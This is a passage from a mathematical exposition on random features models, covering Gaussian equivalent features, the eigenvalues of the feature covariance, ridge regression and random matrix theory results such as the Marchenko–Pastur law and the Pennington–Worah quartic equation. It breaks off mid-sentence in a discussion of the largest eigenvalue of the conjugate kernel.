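# Gaussian Equivalents of Neural Network Features and the Random Features Model

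## Random features and the eigenvalues of a feature covariance

A random features model is a two-layer neural network in which only the second layer is trained. The first layer multiplies the input x, a list of d numbers, by a p × d matrix F whose entries are drawn at random and then held fixed. It then applies a fixed scalar function σ, the activation function, to each of the p results. Common choices are tanh and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The p outputs, σ(Fx), are the features. The second layer computes a weighted sum of the features, w·σ(Fx), and training chooses the p weights in w.

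Theorists study this model because fully trained networks are mostly too hard to analyse. They also study it because, surprisingly, its features often behave like a linear function of the input plus independent Gaussian noise when the input dimension, the number of features and the number of training examples are all large. Replacing the real features with this approximation, called their Gaussian equivalent, then leaves the training and test error unchanged. The eigenvalues of the feature covariance matrix determine why this works and when it fails.

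### A cheap substitute for kernels

The random features model began as a way to speed up kernel methods, in Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht's 2007 paper *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*. A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures the similarity of two inputs, and a kernel method predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. Training uses an n-by-n table of similarities between all pairs of the n training examples. With half a million examples, training a nonlinear support vector machine (the standard kernel classifier) could take days.

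Rahimi and Recht replaced the table with a short list of random numbers for each input, chosen so that the inner product of two lists approximates the kernel. By Bochner's theorem, a suitably scaled kernel that depends only on x − x′ is an average of cosines, cos(ω·(x − x′)), over some probability distribution of frequencies ω. Their method draws p frequencies from this distribution, pairs each with a random phase b, and uses √(2/p)·cos(ω·x + b) as the features. For the Gaussian kernel, the frequencies are Gaussian, so if they form the rows of a matrix F, the features are σ(Fx) with a cosine for σ, ignoring the phases.

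By their bound, 5,000 random frequencies (each used for one cosine and one sine) miss the kernel at any one pair of inputs by more than 0.05 with probability under 0.4%. An ordinary linear fit on the features then replaces the kernel machine. On a census data set with 18,000 examples, 500 frequencies gave 5% error in 36 seconds, against 9% in 13 minutes for an exact support vector machine. On a forest-cover data set with 522,000 examples, the method did much worse than the exact machine, with 11.6% error from 5,000 frequencies against 2.2%, though the exact machine took 44 hours. A different random map, built from randomly placed grids, matched the 2.2% in 25 minutes.

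Rahimi and Recht's 2008 follow-up, *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks*, removed the need for a kernel. It showed that if one draws the parameters of almost any bounded nonlinearity at random and then fits the output weights, the test error is within order 1/√n + 1/√p of the best achievable in a class of functions that put little weight on nonlinearities the random draw rarely produces. They described the method as a shallow neural network with a random first layer, and traced it to the random "associator units" of the earliest neural networks. Among the features they tried were random sigmoids of the form σ(f·x), which is the form the model takes today.

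Most later theory takes up this second reading. Latourelle-Vigeant and Paquette (2023), in *Dyson Equation for Correlated Linearizations and Test Error of Random Features Regression*, describe a network whose first layer stays frozen at its random initialization. This model appeals to theorists because it is nonlinear in the input but linear in the parameters it learns. Mei and Montanari (2020), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, point out that its number of parameters p can also grow while the input dimension d stays fixed, whereas in a linear model the two are equal.

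### Variance along a direction

The model's features vary with its input, partly together. The population feature covariance Σ is the p-by-p matrix of the features' covariances over the input distribution. With F held fixed, Σ is a property of the network and the data source, and it cannot be observed directly. One can instead compute the sample feature covariance from the n training examples. If the matrix Z contains their features, one row per example, and the features have mean zero, the sample covariance is ZᵀZ/n.

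An eigenvector of a covariance matrix is a direction in feature space, or a weighted combination of features, and its eigenvalue is the variance of that combination. For example, two features with variance 1 and correlation 0.9 have a covariance matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 off it. Its eigenvectors are the sum and the difference of the two features, scaled to unit length, with eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1. The features mostly vary together, so their difference has only a nineteenth of the variance of their sum. If the features were identical, their difference would always be zero, and so would its eigenvalue.

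The n-by-n matrix ZZᵀ holds the inner products between training examples instead of between features. It is the Gram matrix, also called the conjugate kernel in the neural network literature, and is the random approximation to Rahimi and Recht's table of similarities. It has the same nonzero eigenvalues as ZᵀZ, because if ZᵀZv = sv, then multiplying both sides by Z gives ZZᵀ(Zv) = s(Zv). Papers therefore switch freely between the two matrices, and a result about the spectrum (the set of eigenvalues) of one also applies to the other.

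### Why ridge regression depends on eigenvalues

The usual way to choose the output weights is ridge regression, which Hoerl and Kennard proposed in 1970. It minimizes the squared training error plus a penalty λ on the squared size of the weights:

$$\hat w=\arg\min_w\ \|y-Zw\|^2+\lambda\|w\|^2=(Z^\top Z+\lambda I)^{-1}Z^\top y .$$

Here y is the list of training labels. The penalty adds λ to every eigenvalue of ZᵀZ, so the inverse exists even when some eigenvalues are zero. (Papers scale λ in different ways, so its values are not comparable between them.)

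Expanding the solution in eigenvectors, as the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) does through the singular value decomposition, shows what the penalty does. Let v be an eigenvector of ZᵀZ with eigenvalue s, and let u be the pattern of values that the combination v takes across the n training examples, scaled to length one. Ridge regression measures how much of u the labels contain, and fits that amount times

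$$\frac{s}{s+\lambda}.$$

If 100 training examples reproduce the covariance of the two-feature example exactly, the eigenvalues of ZᵀZ are 190 and 10. With λ = 10, the model fits 95% of the label pattern along the sum and 50% of the pattern along the difference. It fits almost none of the pattern along a direction whose eigenvalue s is far below λ.

The penalty adds bias, because the same factor shrinks real signal, but it lowers variance. Hastie (2020) derives in *Ridge Regularization* that label noise of variance τ² gives the fitted coefficient along v a variance of τ²s/(s+λ)². Without a penalty, this variance is τ²/s, which grows without bound as s goes to zero. In the example, the penalty cuts the variance along the difference from τ²/10 to τ²/40. In Hastie's simulation with 100 examples and 54 variables, the unpenalized coefficients are unbiased but vary widely, and the ridge coefficients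 are much closer to the truth.

But a small eigenvalue along v leads to a large test error only when the training sample understates the variance along v. The fit then has a huge coefficient in a direction where new inputs vary a lot. If new inputs vary along v as little as the training inputs did, the large coefficient multiplies a small number, and the direction adds τ²/n to the expected test error whatever its eigenvalue. We therefore need to know how far the sample eigenvalues are from the population ones.

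Letting λ tend to zero gives the "ridgeless" solution. When there are more features than examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training data exactly, and the ridgeless solution is the shortest of them.

### Three ways to be large

Theorems about these matrices hold in a limit, and the result depends on which limit is taken. Classical statistics keeps p fixed and sends n to infinity. *Limits of spiked random matrices I* (2010) recounts that each sample eigenvalue then converges to its population counterpart, with errors of order 1/√n.

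A second limit keeps the training set fixed and sends the width p to infinity. Each entry of the Gram matrix, divided by p, is an average over p independent random features, so it converges to its expected value. The number of entries, n², stays fixed, so the whole matrix converges too. The randomness of F disappears, and the network becomes a kernel method with a fixed kernel. This link between wide random networks and kernels goes back to Radford Neal's 1996 work.

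In the proportional regime, d, p and n all go to infinity with their ratios fixed. Each entry of the sample covariance still has an error of only about 1/√n, but a p-by-p matrix of small, roughly independent errors has eigenvalues about √p times the size of one entry. The errors therefore shift the spectrum by an amount of order √(p/n), which does not shrink. Liao and Mahoney (2025), in *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning*, state formally that the sample covariance does not converge to the population covariance in spectral norm (the largest stretch the difference between them applies to any unit vector). The Gram matrix has the same problem with n and p exchanged. Rahimi and Recht's guarantee for a single pair of inputs still holds, but it gives little information about eigenvalues.

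The proportional regime is the more realistic model of a network whose width is comparable to the size of its training set. It also allows p/n to vary through 1, the interpolation threshold. At this threshold, the model first fits its training data exactly, and the test error can peak before falling again as p/n grows ("double descent").

### The spectrum of pure noise

Johnstone's *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices* gives a small example of how widely sample eigenvalues can spread. The data are ten observations of ten independent Gaussian variables, each with variance 1, so all ten population eigenvalues equal 1. A typical sample covariance has the eigenvalues 0.003, 0.036, 0.095, 0.16, 0.30, 0.51, 0.78, 1.12, 1.40 and 3.07. The population has the same variance in every direction, but someone who saw only these numbers would conclude that the data had a few strong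 directions and several nearly empty ones.

Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur found the general law in 1967. For independent variables of variance 1, as p and n grow with p/n → γ, the histogram of sample eigenvalues converges to the density

$$g(t)=\frac{1}{2\pi\gamma t}\sqrt{4\gamma-(t-1-\gamma)^2}$$

on the interval from (1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)², the two points where the square root reaches zero. With four times as many examples as variables the eigenvalues fill the interval from 1/4 to 9/4. With equal numbers they fill 0 to 4. When γ is above 1, a fraction 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues are exactly zero, because n data points cannot span p dimensions. As γ goes to zero the interval closes on 1 and the classical result returns.

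The eigenvalues spread out because of a selection effect. In a large sample, the variance along any direction fixed in advance is close to 1. But the top sample eigenvector is the direction in which the sample varies most, and when the space has as many dimensions as there are data points, there are so many directions that the sample variance is large along some of them by chance. Others are nearly perpendicular to every data point, and these give the eigenvalues near zero.

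These directions ruin an unpenalized fit. The true variance is 1 in every direction, so noise of variance τ² adds τ²/(nŝ) to the test error for each sample eigenvalue ŝ. For Johnstone's ten numbers the total is about 39τ², of which 33τ² comes from the eigenvalue 0.003. If the sample eigenvalues had all been 1, the total would have been τ². A penalty of λ = 1 reduces it to about 1.3τ², but the fit then captures only 3% of any signal along the weakest direction. The large-scale version follows from a formula of Liao and Mahoney's. Without a penalty, and with fewer variables than examples, noise adds τ²γ/(1 − γ) to the test error, compared with τ²γ in the classical limit. At γ = 0.9 these are 9τ² and 0.9τ².

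### The obstacle

The Marchenko–Pastur law does not require Gaussian data. Liao and Mahoney state a general form for data vectors that are linear mixtures of independent, light-tailed entries. The mixture can have any well-behaved covariance, and the limit depends on the entries only through their mean and variance.

The existing theory does not cover σ(Fx) when σ is nonlinear. If σ were the identity, the features would be Fx, a linear mixture of the d inputs, and the theory would need little adjustment. A nonlinear σ makes the features non-Gaussian. With ReLU and Gaussian inputs, for example, each feature is exactly zero half the time. The features also depend on one another in a way that no linear mixing reproduces. When p exceeds d, the p features are functions of only d inputs, so the feature vectors lie on a curved d-dimensional surface in p-dimensional space.

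Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, list tools that cannot be applied to random features because they work only on Gaussian vectors. These include the Gaussian min-max theorems, which yield exact errors for many other learning problems. Even a complete description of the eigenvalues would not determine the test error, which also depends on how the labels line up with the eigenvectors. The work that handled the non-Gaussian features still started with the eigenvalues, and found that in the proportional regime σ affects them only through the coefficients μ0, μ1 and μ*, which are computed from averages over a Gaussian variable.

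## How a nonlinearity turns zero eigenvalues into small ones

The idea first appeared in work on kernel matrices, the n-by-n tables of similarities between data points. Many kernels compute a similarity by applying a fixed function f to an inner product, so that the entry for points i and j is f(xᵢ·xⱼ/d). El Karoui (2010), in *The spectrum of kernel random matrices*, studied the eigenvalues of such a matrix when the dimension d is comparable to n. For a smooth f and data with independent entries of variance 1, he proved that the matrix is close to

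$$\Big(f(0)+\frac{f''(0)}{2d}\Big)\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top+f'(0)\,\frac{XX^\top}{d}+\big(f(1)-f(0)-f'(0)\big)I .$$

Here X has the data points as rows and 11ᵀ is the matrix whose entries are all 1. The error in every eigenvalue goes to zero as d and n grow together. Apart from the all-ones term, the approximation is a linear kernel plus a multiple of the identity. If f is the exponential function, the multiple is e − 2 ≈ 0.72. When there are more points than dimensions, the linear kernel XXᵀ/d has n − d zero eigenvalues, and the exponential moves them to about 0.72.

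This happens because high-dimensional random vectors are nearly orthogonal. Off the diagonal, xᵢ·xⱼ/d is typically about 1/√d, so only the values of f near 0 matter, and a smooth f is almost linear there. On the diagonal, xᵢ·xᵢ/d is close to 1, where the linear approximation gives f(0) + f′(0) instead of f(1). The difference, f(1) − f(0) − f′(0), is the coefficient of the identity.

El Karoui called this result surprising because people use nonlinear kernels to find structure that linear methods miss. He also warned that his argument depends on the data points being nearly orthogonal and nearly equal in length, which may not be true of real data sets.

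Cheng and Singer (2012), in *The Spectrum of Random Inner-product Kernel Matrices*, dropped the requirement that f be smooth. They multiplied the inner products by √d before applying f, so f's inputs were of order 1 and a straight line no longer approximated f well over their range. They also set the diagonal to zero, which removes El Karoui's multiple of the identity. The limiting spectrum then depends on f only through its total variance and the size of its linear part. The linear part contributes a Marchenko–Pastur spectrum, and the rest contributes a semicircle, the spectrum of a symmetric matrix of independent noise. For sign(x), the linear part accounts for 2/π (64%) of the variance. Cheng and Singer simulated this case with 4,000 points in 400 and in 8,000 dimensions, and compared the eigenvalue histograms with the predicted curves. If f is smooth and the inner products are not rescaled,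 the semicircle vanishes and the spectrum agrees with El Karoui's.

The population covariance of random features behaves like El Karoui's matrix, with the weight vectors in place of the data points. This holds even when σ has a kink or a jump, because averaging over inputs smooths σ out.

### Hermite polynomials

Cheng and Singer separated the linear part from the rest with Hermite polynomials, and nearly all later work on random features does the same. The first few are

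$$He_0=1,\quad He_1=z,\quad He_2=z^2-1,\quad He_3=z^3-3z .$$

For a standard Gaussian variable z, any two of these polynomials are uncorrelated, and the average of He_k(z)² is k!. Dividing He_k by √k! therefore gives functions h_k of size 1 that act like perpendicular axes. Any activation function for which σ(z)² has a finite average can be expanded along them:

$$\sigma(z)=\sum_{k\ge 0}c_k h_k(z),\qquad c_k=\mathbb E[\sigma(z)h_k(z)] .$$

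The coefficient c₀ is the mean of σ(z), written μ0. The coefficient c₁ = E[zσ(z)] is the slope of the best straight-line fit to σ, written μ1. As with perpendicular axes in ordinary space, the squared coefficients add up to the average of σ(z)². The part of σ that is neither constant nor linear therefore has variance

$$\mu_*^2=\sum_{k\ge 2}c_k^2=\mathbb E[\sigma(z)^2]-\mu_0^2-\mu_1^2 .$$

### From one activation to the whole covariance matrix

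Suppose the input x is standard Gaussian and the rows f₁, …, f_p of F are random vectors of length 1. Feature i is σ(fᵢ·x). For two features i and j, u = fᵢ·x and v = fⱼ·x are standard Gaussians with correlation ρ = fᵢ·fⱼ, the (i, j) entry of FFᵀ.

Hermite polynomials of correlated Gaussians obey a simple rule. The function exp(tu − t²/2) equals the sum of tᵏHe_k(u)/k! over all k. If one multiplies it by exp(sv − s²/2) and averages over u and v, the result is exp(ρts). Matching the powers of t and s on the two sides gives

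$$\mathbb E[h_j(u)h_k(v)]=\begin{cases}\rho^k & j=k\\ 0 & j\neq k.\end{cases}$$

So each degree of one feature correlates only with the same degree of the other, and the correlation shrinks as a power of ρ. The covariance of the two features is the sum of c_k²ρᵏ over all degrees from 1 up. For the whole matrix,

$$\Sigma=\sum_{k\ge1}c_k^2\,(FF^\top)^{\circ k},$$

where the small circle means that each entry is raised to the k-th power separately.

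Every diagonal entry of FFᵀ is 1 and stays 1 when raised to any power. The off-diagonal entries are inner products of random unit vectors, with typical size 1/√d. For d = 100 they are about 0.1 in size, their squares about 0.01 and their cubes about 0.001. The higher entrywise powers of FFᵀ are therefore nearly the identity matrix.

Small entries can still add up to a large eigenvalue, so the sizes need checking. At degree 3, the p² off-diagonal entries are each about d^(−3/2), and the square root of the sum of their squares is about p/d^(3/2). This bounds every eigenvalue they can produce, and it goes to zero when p grows in proportion to d. Higher degrees are smaller still. Degree 1 has to stay, because its entries of size 1/√d produce eigenvalues of order 1. Degree 2 leaves a correction, which the section on input length below works out. Otherwise,

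$$\Sigma\approx\mu_1^2FF^\top+\mu_*^2 I .$$

The nonlinearity adds μ*² to every eigenvalue of the linear part, including the zeros.

Hu and Lu proved this approximation for odd activation functions with three bounded derivatives. The error in any eigenvalue is at most of order 1/√p, up to powers of log p. Their weight vectors are Gaussian, so the lengths vary slightly around 1, and part of the proof shows that this variation does not matter.

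It is easy to write down features that have this covariance exactly:

$$\mu_0\mathbf 1+\mu_1Fx+\mu_*\,\xi ,$$

where ξ is a vector of p independent standard Gaussians, drawn afresh for each input. These are the Gaussian equivalent features. Their covariance is μ1²FFᵀ from the linear part plus μ*²I from the noise.

### Eigenvalues for a network with 200 features

For ReLU, μ0 = 1/√(2π) = 0.399 and μ1 = 0.5. ReLU sets half of a Gaussian's values to zero, so the average of σ(z)² is 0.5. Subtracting 0.159 for the mean and 0.25 for the linear part leaves μ*² = 0.091.

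El Karoui's formula gives the same number. Liao and Couillet (2018), in *On the Spectrum of Random Features Maps of High Dimensional Data*, list the average product of two features for common activations. For ReLU and unit vectors with inner product t, it is

$$\kappa(t)=\frac{t\arccos(-t)+\sqrt{1-t^2}}{2\pi}.$$

This function has κ(0) = 0.159, κ′(0) = 0.25 and κ(1) = 0.5, so the miss κ(1) − κ(0) − κ′(0) is again 0.091. Although ReLU has a kink at zero, κ is smooth there.

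With d = 100 inputs and p = 200 features, the covariance would be FFᵀ if σ were the identity. The features would then be linear combinations of 100 inputs, so FFᵀ would have rank 100 and half of its 200 eigenvalues would be exactly zero. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, the other 100 would run from about 0.17 to 5.83. With ReLU, the zeros move to about 0.091. The other eigenvalues are multiplied by μ1² = 0.25 and then increased by 0.091, so they run from about 0.13 to 1.55.

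Of the other activations in the table, tanh is the closest to a straight line for inputs of typical size. Only 7% of its variance is nonlinear, and its small eigenvalues are correspondingly smaller.

| Activation | μ0 | μ1 | μ*² | 100 eigenvalues near | The other 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.399 | 0.500 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.13 to 1.55 |
| tanh | 0 | 0.606 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.09 to 2.17 |
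| sign | 0 | 0.798 | 0.363 | 0.363 | 0.47 to 4.07 |
| Absolute value | 0.798 | 0 | 0.363 | 0.363 | 0.363, except one near 1 |

These are limiting values. In an actual ReLU network of this size, the squared terms that the approximation drops spread the small eigenvalues roughly 0.02 to either side of 0.091. This spread shrinks like 1/√d as the network grows.

The absolute value function is even, so it has no linear part. The feature covariance therefore has no FFᵀ term, and all but one of its eigenvalues are about equal.

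The small eigenvalues affect regression. In a linear network, weights on the 100 null directions have no effect on the output. In a ReLU network, each of these directions has variance 0.091 on new inputs, so training can use them to fit the labels, and errors in their weights affect test predictions. When p is much larger than n, the noise also adds about pμ*² to every eigenvalue of the Gram matrix ZZᵀ, as a ridge penalty of that size would. The next section derives the spectrum observed in n samples, which is a further distortion of the population spectrum.

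### The length of the input

The squares of the off-diagonal entries of FFᵀ are small, about 1/d each, but none of them is negative. Their average therefore does not cancel, and the degree-2 term contributes

$$\frac{c_2^2}{d}\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top .$$

This matrix has one nonzero eigenvalue, c₂²p/d, which does not vanish when p and d grow together. Its eigenvector gives every feature the same weight, so the correction is a small fluctuation that all the features share.

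The fluctuation comes from the length of the input. For a fixed x and many random weight vectors, the average feature is approximately

$$\mu_0+\frac{c_2}{\sqrt2}\Big(\frac{\|x\|^2}{d}-1\Big).$$

When d = 100, the length of a Gaussian input varies by about 7%. If c₂ is positive, a longer input raises all the features slightly, and the variance of this common rise is c₂²/d. For example, doubling x doubles every feature when the nonlinearity is the absolute value function.

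The size of the correction depends on σ. ReLU has c₂² = 0.080, which is most of its μ*². In the example with 200 features, the extra term has eigenvalue 0.16, which is too small to push an eigenvalue past the top of the range at 1.55. The term has rank one, so it can pull at most one eigenvalue out of the cluster near 0.091. The absolute value function has c₂² = 0.318 and no linear part to obscure the correction, so the average feature has an eigenvalue near 1 while the rest are near 0.363.

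An odd function such as tanh has no even-degree terms, so c₂ = 0 and the correction is absent. This is one reason proofs often begin with odd activations.

Subtracting each feature's mean does not remove the correction, because the correction is a fluctuation around that mean. Without this subtraction, the second-moment matrix gains another all-ones term, μ0²11ᵀ, with the much larger eigenvalue μ0²p, which is about 32 for ReLU in the example.

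Placing the inputs on a sphere of radius √d removes the correction, because all inputs then have the same length. *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods* (2021) contains the matching expansion, in which spherical harmonics replace the Hermite polynomials. For unit weight vectors, the degree-2 term involves (dρ² − 1)/(d − 1) instead of ρ². Since ρ² has average 1/d for random weight vectors, this quantity has average zero, and the all-ones term disappears. A lemma in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) shows that odd activations still have no even-degree terms on the sphere.

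Differences in the lengths of the weight vectors can have a similar effect. Benigni and Péché (2022), in *Largest Eigenvalues of the Conjugate Kernel of Single-Layered Neural Networks*, simulated networks with different weight distributions. With random-sign (Bernoulli) weights, no eigenvalue separated from the bulk. When each weight was Gaussian with probability 3/4 and a random sign otherwise, one eigenvalue separated, and with fully Gaussian weights it moved further out. Rows of random signs all have the same length, but Gaussian rows differ in length, which gives their features slightly different means.

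The correction is sometimes useful. Liao and Couillet studied data from several Gaussian classes, using the Gram matrix averaged over the random weights. They found the same three terms: a linear term, a multiple of the identity and a finite-rank term. In their setting, the linear term carries information about differences between the classes' means, and the finite-rank term about differences between their covariances. The odd activation erf could not separate two classes that differed only in covariance, but ReLU could. The absolute value function could not separate classes that differed only in mean.

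### In what sense the added term is noise

For one feature, the split into parts reads

$$\sigma(z)=\mu_0+\mu_1z+r(z),$$

where r collects all the terms of degree 2 and higher. Kanazawa (2026), in *Widely Linear Gaussian Equivalence for Complex Random Features*, extends this split to complex numbers and notes its resemblance to a decomposition in signal processing that goes back to Bussgang in 1952. For ReLU the residual has a simple form. Since max(z, 0) = z/2 + |z|/2, it is r(z) = |z|/2 − 0.399.

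The residual of a feature is uncorrelated with every linear function of the input. Any linear function a·x can be split into a multiple of f·x and a remainder that is independent of f·x. The residual is uncorrelated with the multiple by construction, and with the remainder because the two are independent. The residuals of two different features are also almost uncorrelated, because their covariance is only about c₂²/d.

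But once F is fixed, the residual is a deterministic function of the input. A real network produces the same features each time it is given the same input, whereas the Gaussian equivalent draws new noise. For ReLU, f·x determines the residual exactly. The 200 residuals in the example are all functions of the same 100 numbers, so they cannot be independent.

The residual acts like noise in the proportional regime because it is too weakly related to any particular nonlinear target for regression to exploit it. Suppose that the target is h₂(u·x), a quadratic function of the input along one direction u. The rule for correlated Gaussians gives feature i a covariance of c₂(fᵢ·u)² with this target, which is about c₂/d. Combining all p features optimally explains at most a share

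$$\frac{3c_2^2}{\mu_*^2}\cdot\frac{p}{d^2}$$

of the target's variance. With ReLU, d = 100 and p = 200, this is about 5%, and it goes to zero if p grows in proportion to d. Training on infinitely many examples would not help.

Labels that depend on the input through a projection u·x have the same property. If the inputs have no preferred direction, each feature is nearly independent of the projection. Only the first Hermite coefficient then connects the features to the labels, according to *Input-Label Correlation Governs a Linear-to-Nonlinear Transition* (2024), so the network can learn only the linear part of the target.

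This reasoning fails when p reaches the order of d², because the bound then no longer limits anything. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, analysed networks in which both n and p grow like d². For a target that depends on a single direction, the degree-2 part of the features adds a recognisably non-Gaussian component to the fitted predictor. The Gaussian equivalent then gives the wrong error unless the training and test losses are both quadratic.

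The approximation also requires the off-diagonal entries of the preactivation covariance to be small. If the inputs vary far more in some directions than in others, as with power-law data, these entries can be larger, and higher-degree terms can then matter too.

### Fisher and Hessian matrices

Nonlinearities have a similar effect on matrices that describe the training of all the weights, including F. One is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much information the data carry about each combination of parameters. For a network with Gaussian label noise, it is proportional to the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its parameters. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, contains the same average and a term that depends on the prediction errors.

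In a linear network with output w·Fx, every entry of g is linear in x. The derivative with respect to Fᵢⱼ is wᵢxⱼ, and the derivative with respect to wᵢ is fᵢ·x, so the average of ggᵀ has rank at most d. With d = 100 and p = 200, the network has 20,200 parameters, and at least 20,100 eigenvalues are zero. Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021), in *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, derived exact ranks for linear networks of any depth and found that the rank of the full Hessian depends on the sum of the hidden-layer widths, whereas the number of parameters depends on products of widths.

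With a nonlinear σ, the derivative with respect to Fᵢⱼ becomes wᵢσ′(fᵢ·x)xⱼ. The average of σ′(z) is μ1, and the variation of σ′ around this average adds nonlinear functions of x. Even with a weak nonlinearity such as σ(z) = z + ε·tanh(z), eigenvalues that were zero become positive. The varying part of σ′ is proportional to ε, so these eigenvalues are proportional to ε², as is μ*² in the feature covariance.

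The new eigenvalues are much smaller than the old ones. If the output weights are of similar size, the linear part produces d eigenvalues of about μ1²(w₁² + … + w_p²), while the varying part produces many eigenvalues of about Var(σ′)wᵢ². For ReLU, μ1² and Var(σ′) are both 1/4, so the old eigenvalues are about p times larger. This probably explains why Singh and colleagues found that their formulas for linear networks still estimated the numerical rank of ReLU and tanh networks well, since numerical rank ignores eigenvalues below a small cutoff.

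A small nonzero eigenvalue adds as much to the exact rank as a large one. Seroussi and Zeitouni (2021), in *Lower Bounds on the Generalization Error of Nonlinear Learning Models*, showed that any unbiased method of estimating the network has an expected test error of at least τ²/n times the expected rank of the Fisher matrix, where τ² is the variance of the label noise. The rank is at most 100 for the linear network above. It is large for standard nonlinear networks in high dimension, and Seroussi and Zeitouni concluded that a successful learning method for such networks has to be biased, as ridge regression is.

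## The full spectrum of random networks, from one layer to many

Ridge regression uses the sample covariance of the features, whose eigenvalues are more spread out than those of the population covariance when n is comparable to p. Random matrix theory calculates the sample eigenvalues by replacing their list with a function.

### The Stieltjes transform

For a matrix with eigenvalues s₁, …, s_p, the Stieltjes transform is

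$$m(z)=\frac1p\sum_{i=1}^p\frac{1}{s_i-z},$$

where z is any complex number that is not an eigenvalue. (Some papers flip the sign.) It equals the average diagonal entry of the inverse of the matrix after subtracting z from its diagonal. At a negative number z = −λ, this is the inverse in the ridge regression formula, with λ measured on the scale of the covariance eigenvalues. The quantity 1 − λm(−λ) is then the average of s/(s + λ), the fraction of each label pattern that the model fits.

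The function also determines the eigenvalues. At z = x + iε, slightly above the real axis, the imaginary part of 1/(s − z) is ε/((s − x)² + ε²), a narrow bump in x centred at s. Adding up the bumps gives a blurred histogram of the spectrum, and the blur disappears as ε goes to zero.

An equation for m is easier to find than one for the eigenvalues themselves, because removing one example out of n barely changes the average of the inverse. Comparing the matrices with and without that example leads, in the proportional limit, to the Marchenko–Pastur equation for a general population covariance. Writing m for m(−λ), it is

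$$m=\Big\langle\frac{1}{a\,x+\lambda}\Big\rangle_x,\qquad a=1-\frac pn\,(1-\lambda m),$$

where the average runs over the population eigenvalues x. Sampling therefore acts as if it multiplied every population eigenvalue by a. The product p(1 − λm) is the effective number of directions that the regression fits, and a is the fraction of the n examples left over after subtracting it. Since m appears on both sides, one has to solve for it.

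If p = n, all population eigenvalues are 1 and λ = 1, then a = m and the equation becomes m² + m = 1, so m is about 0.618. The population eigenvalues alone would give 0.5. Johnstone's ten sample eigenvalues give 0.69, a fair match to 0.618 for such a small sample.

### The quartic equation

In 2017, Pennington and Worah, in *Nonlinear random matrix theory for deep learning*, found the corresponding equation for random features. They took Gaussian data, independent Gaussian weights and an activation with mean zero, and showed that the limiting spectrum depends on the activation only through two numbers. One is η, the average of σ(z)². The other is ζ, the square of the average slope of σ. In terms of the Hermite coefficients, ζ = μ1² and η − ζ = μ*². Their equation, rewritten for z = −λ with the same a as above, is

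$$\big(1-\lambda m-\mu_*^2\,a m\big)\Big(1+\frac pd\,\mu_1^2\,a m\Big)=\mu_1^2\,a m .$$

Because a is itself linear in m, multiplying out gives a polynomial of degree four.

The proof computes the moments of the spectrum, meaning the averages of its powers. The average of s^k is a sum of products of feature values along closed loops that alternate between features and examples. For k = 2, a loop visits feature i on example α, feature j on example α, feature j on example β and feature i on example β. If i = j or α = β, the loop collapses onto repeated values, and each repeated value contributes the average of σ², which is μ1² + μ*². If all four values are distinct, they are related only by weak correlations around the loop. Only the linear part of σ transmits these at leading order, so each value contributes a factor μ1. The total is

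$$\langle s^2\rangle=\Big(1+\frac pn\Big)(\mu_1^2+\mu_*^2)^2+\frac pd\,\mu_1^4 .$$

Higher powers produce longer loops glued together at their corners, but no new property of σ enters.

The equation shows what the nonlinearity contributes to a fit. With 100 inputs, 200 features, 200 examples and λ = 0.1, the solution for ReLU with its mean subtracted is m = 4.98, so the regression fits about 100 effective directions out of 200. Setting μ* to zero, which leaves a linear network with the same μ1, gives m = 6.58 and about 68 effective directions.

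When μ* = 0, the quartic equation reduces to the known cubic for a product of two Gaussian matrices, which is what a linear network with Gaussian data produces. When μ1 = 0, it reduces to the quadratic equation of the Marchenko–Pastur law.

Pennington and Worah also used m to predict how well such a network can memorize random labels. The training error can be computed from the derivative of m, because it is the average of λ²/(s + λ)² over the eigenvalues s of the Gram matrix. Without a penalty, any nonlinear network leaves a fraction 1 − p/n of the label variance unexplained, or nothing if p exceeds n. A linear network is also limited by its d inputs. With 150 examples in the network above, a linear σ leaves a third of the variance unexplained, while a nonlinear σ fits all the labels. If σ is nearly linear, however, fitting them requires an extremely small λ, because the directions that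 the fit relies on have variance of only about μ*². Simulations with randomly chosen fifth-degree polynomials as activations matched the predicted curves.

### Proofs, and what they added

The 2017 proof in *Nonlinear random matrix theory for deep learning* was incomplete. A NIPS reviewer asked why a statement in the supplement was labeled a lemma when its text included the admission that "a proof is still lacking", but still considered the paper a good theoretical contribution.

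Benigni and Péché (2019), in *Eigenvalue distribution of some nonlinear models of random matrices*, proved that the same quartic law holds when the weights and the data have any centred, independent entries with light enough tails, not just Gaussian ones. Their proof requires the activation to be analytic (equal to its own Taylor series near every point), because it first counts loops for polynomials and then approximates other functions by polynomials. This condition allows tanh, the sigmoid and a smoothed ReLU, but not ReLU. Péché also showed in 2019 that a linear map of the data plus independent Gaussian noise has exactly this spectrum, which makes it the Gaussian equivalent at the level of eigenvalues.

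In 2018, Cosme Louart, Zhenyu Liao and Romain Couillet instead held the data fixed and made only the weights random, an approach that Benigni and Péché summarize. Each feature has its own independent weight vector, so the p features are p independent samples of a vector with n entries. The n-by-n Gram matrix is then a sample covariance matrix whose population covariance is the kernel averaged over the weights. For nearly orthogonal data, that averaged kernel is close to El Karoui's linear-plus-identity form. Combining these two steps for Gaussian data gives the quartic again. For general fixed data, the averaged kernel can depend on more than the variance of the weights.

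The universality covers the bulk of the spectrum but not necessarily its largest eigenvalue. In *Largest Eigenvalues of the Conjugate Kernel of Single-Layered Neural Networks*, Benigni and Péché proved that the largest eigenvalue converges to the edge of the bulk if the degree-2 Hermite coefficient c₂ is zero. Otherwise, it can depend on the fourth moments of the weights and the data, which determine how much the lengths of the weight and input vectors vary. When μ1 = 0 and the entries are Gaussian, an eigenvalue separates from the bulk if

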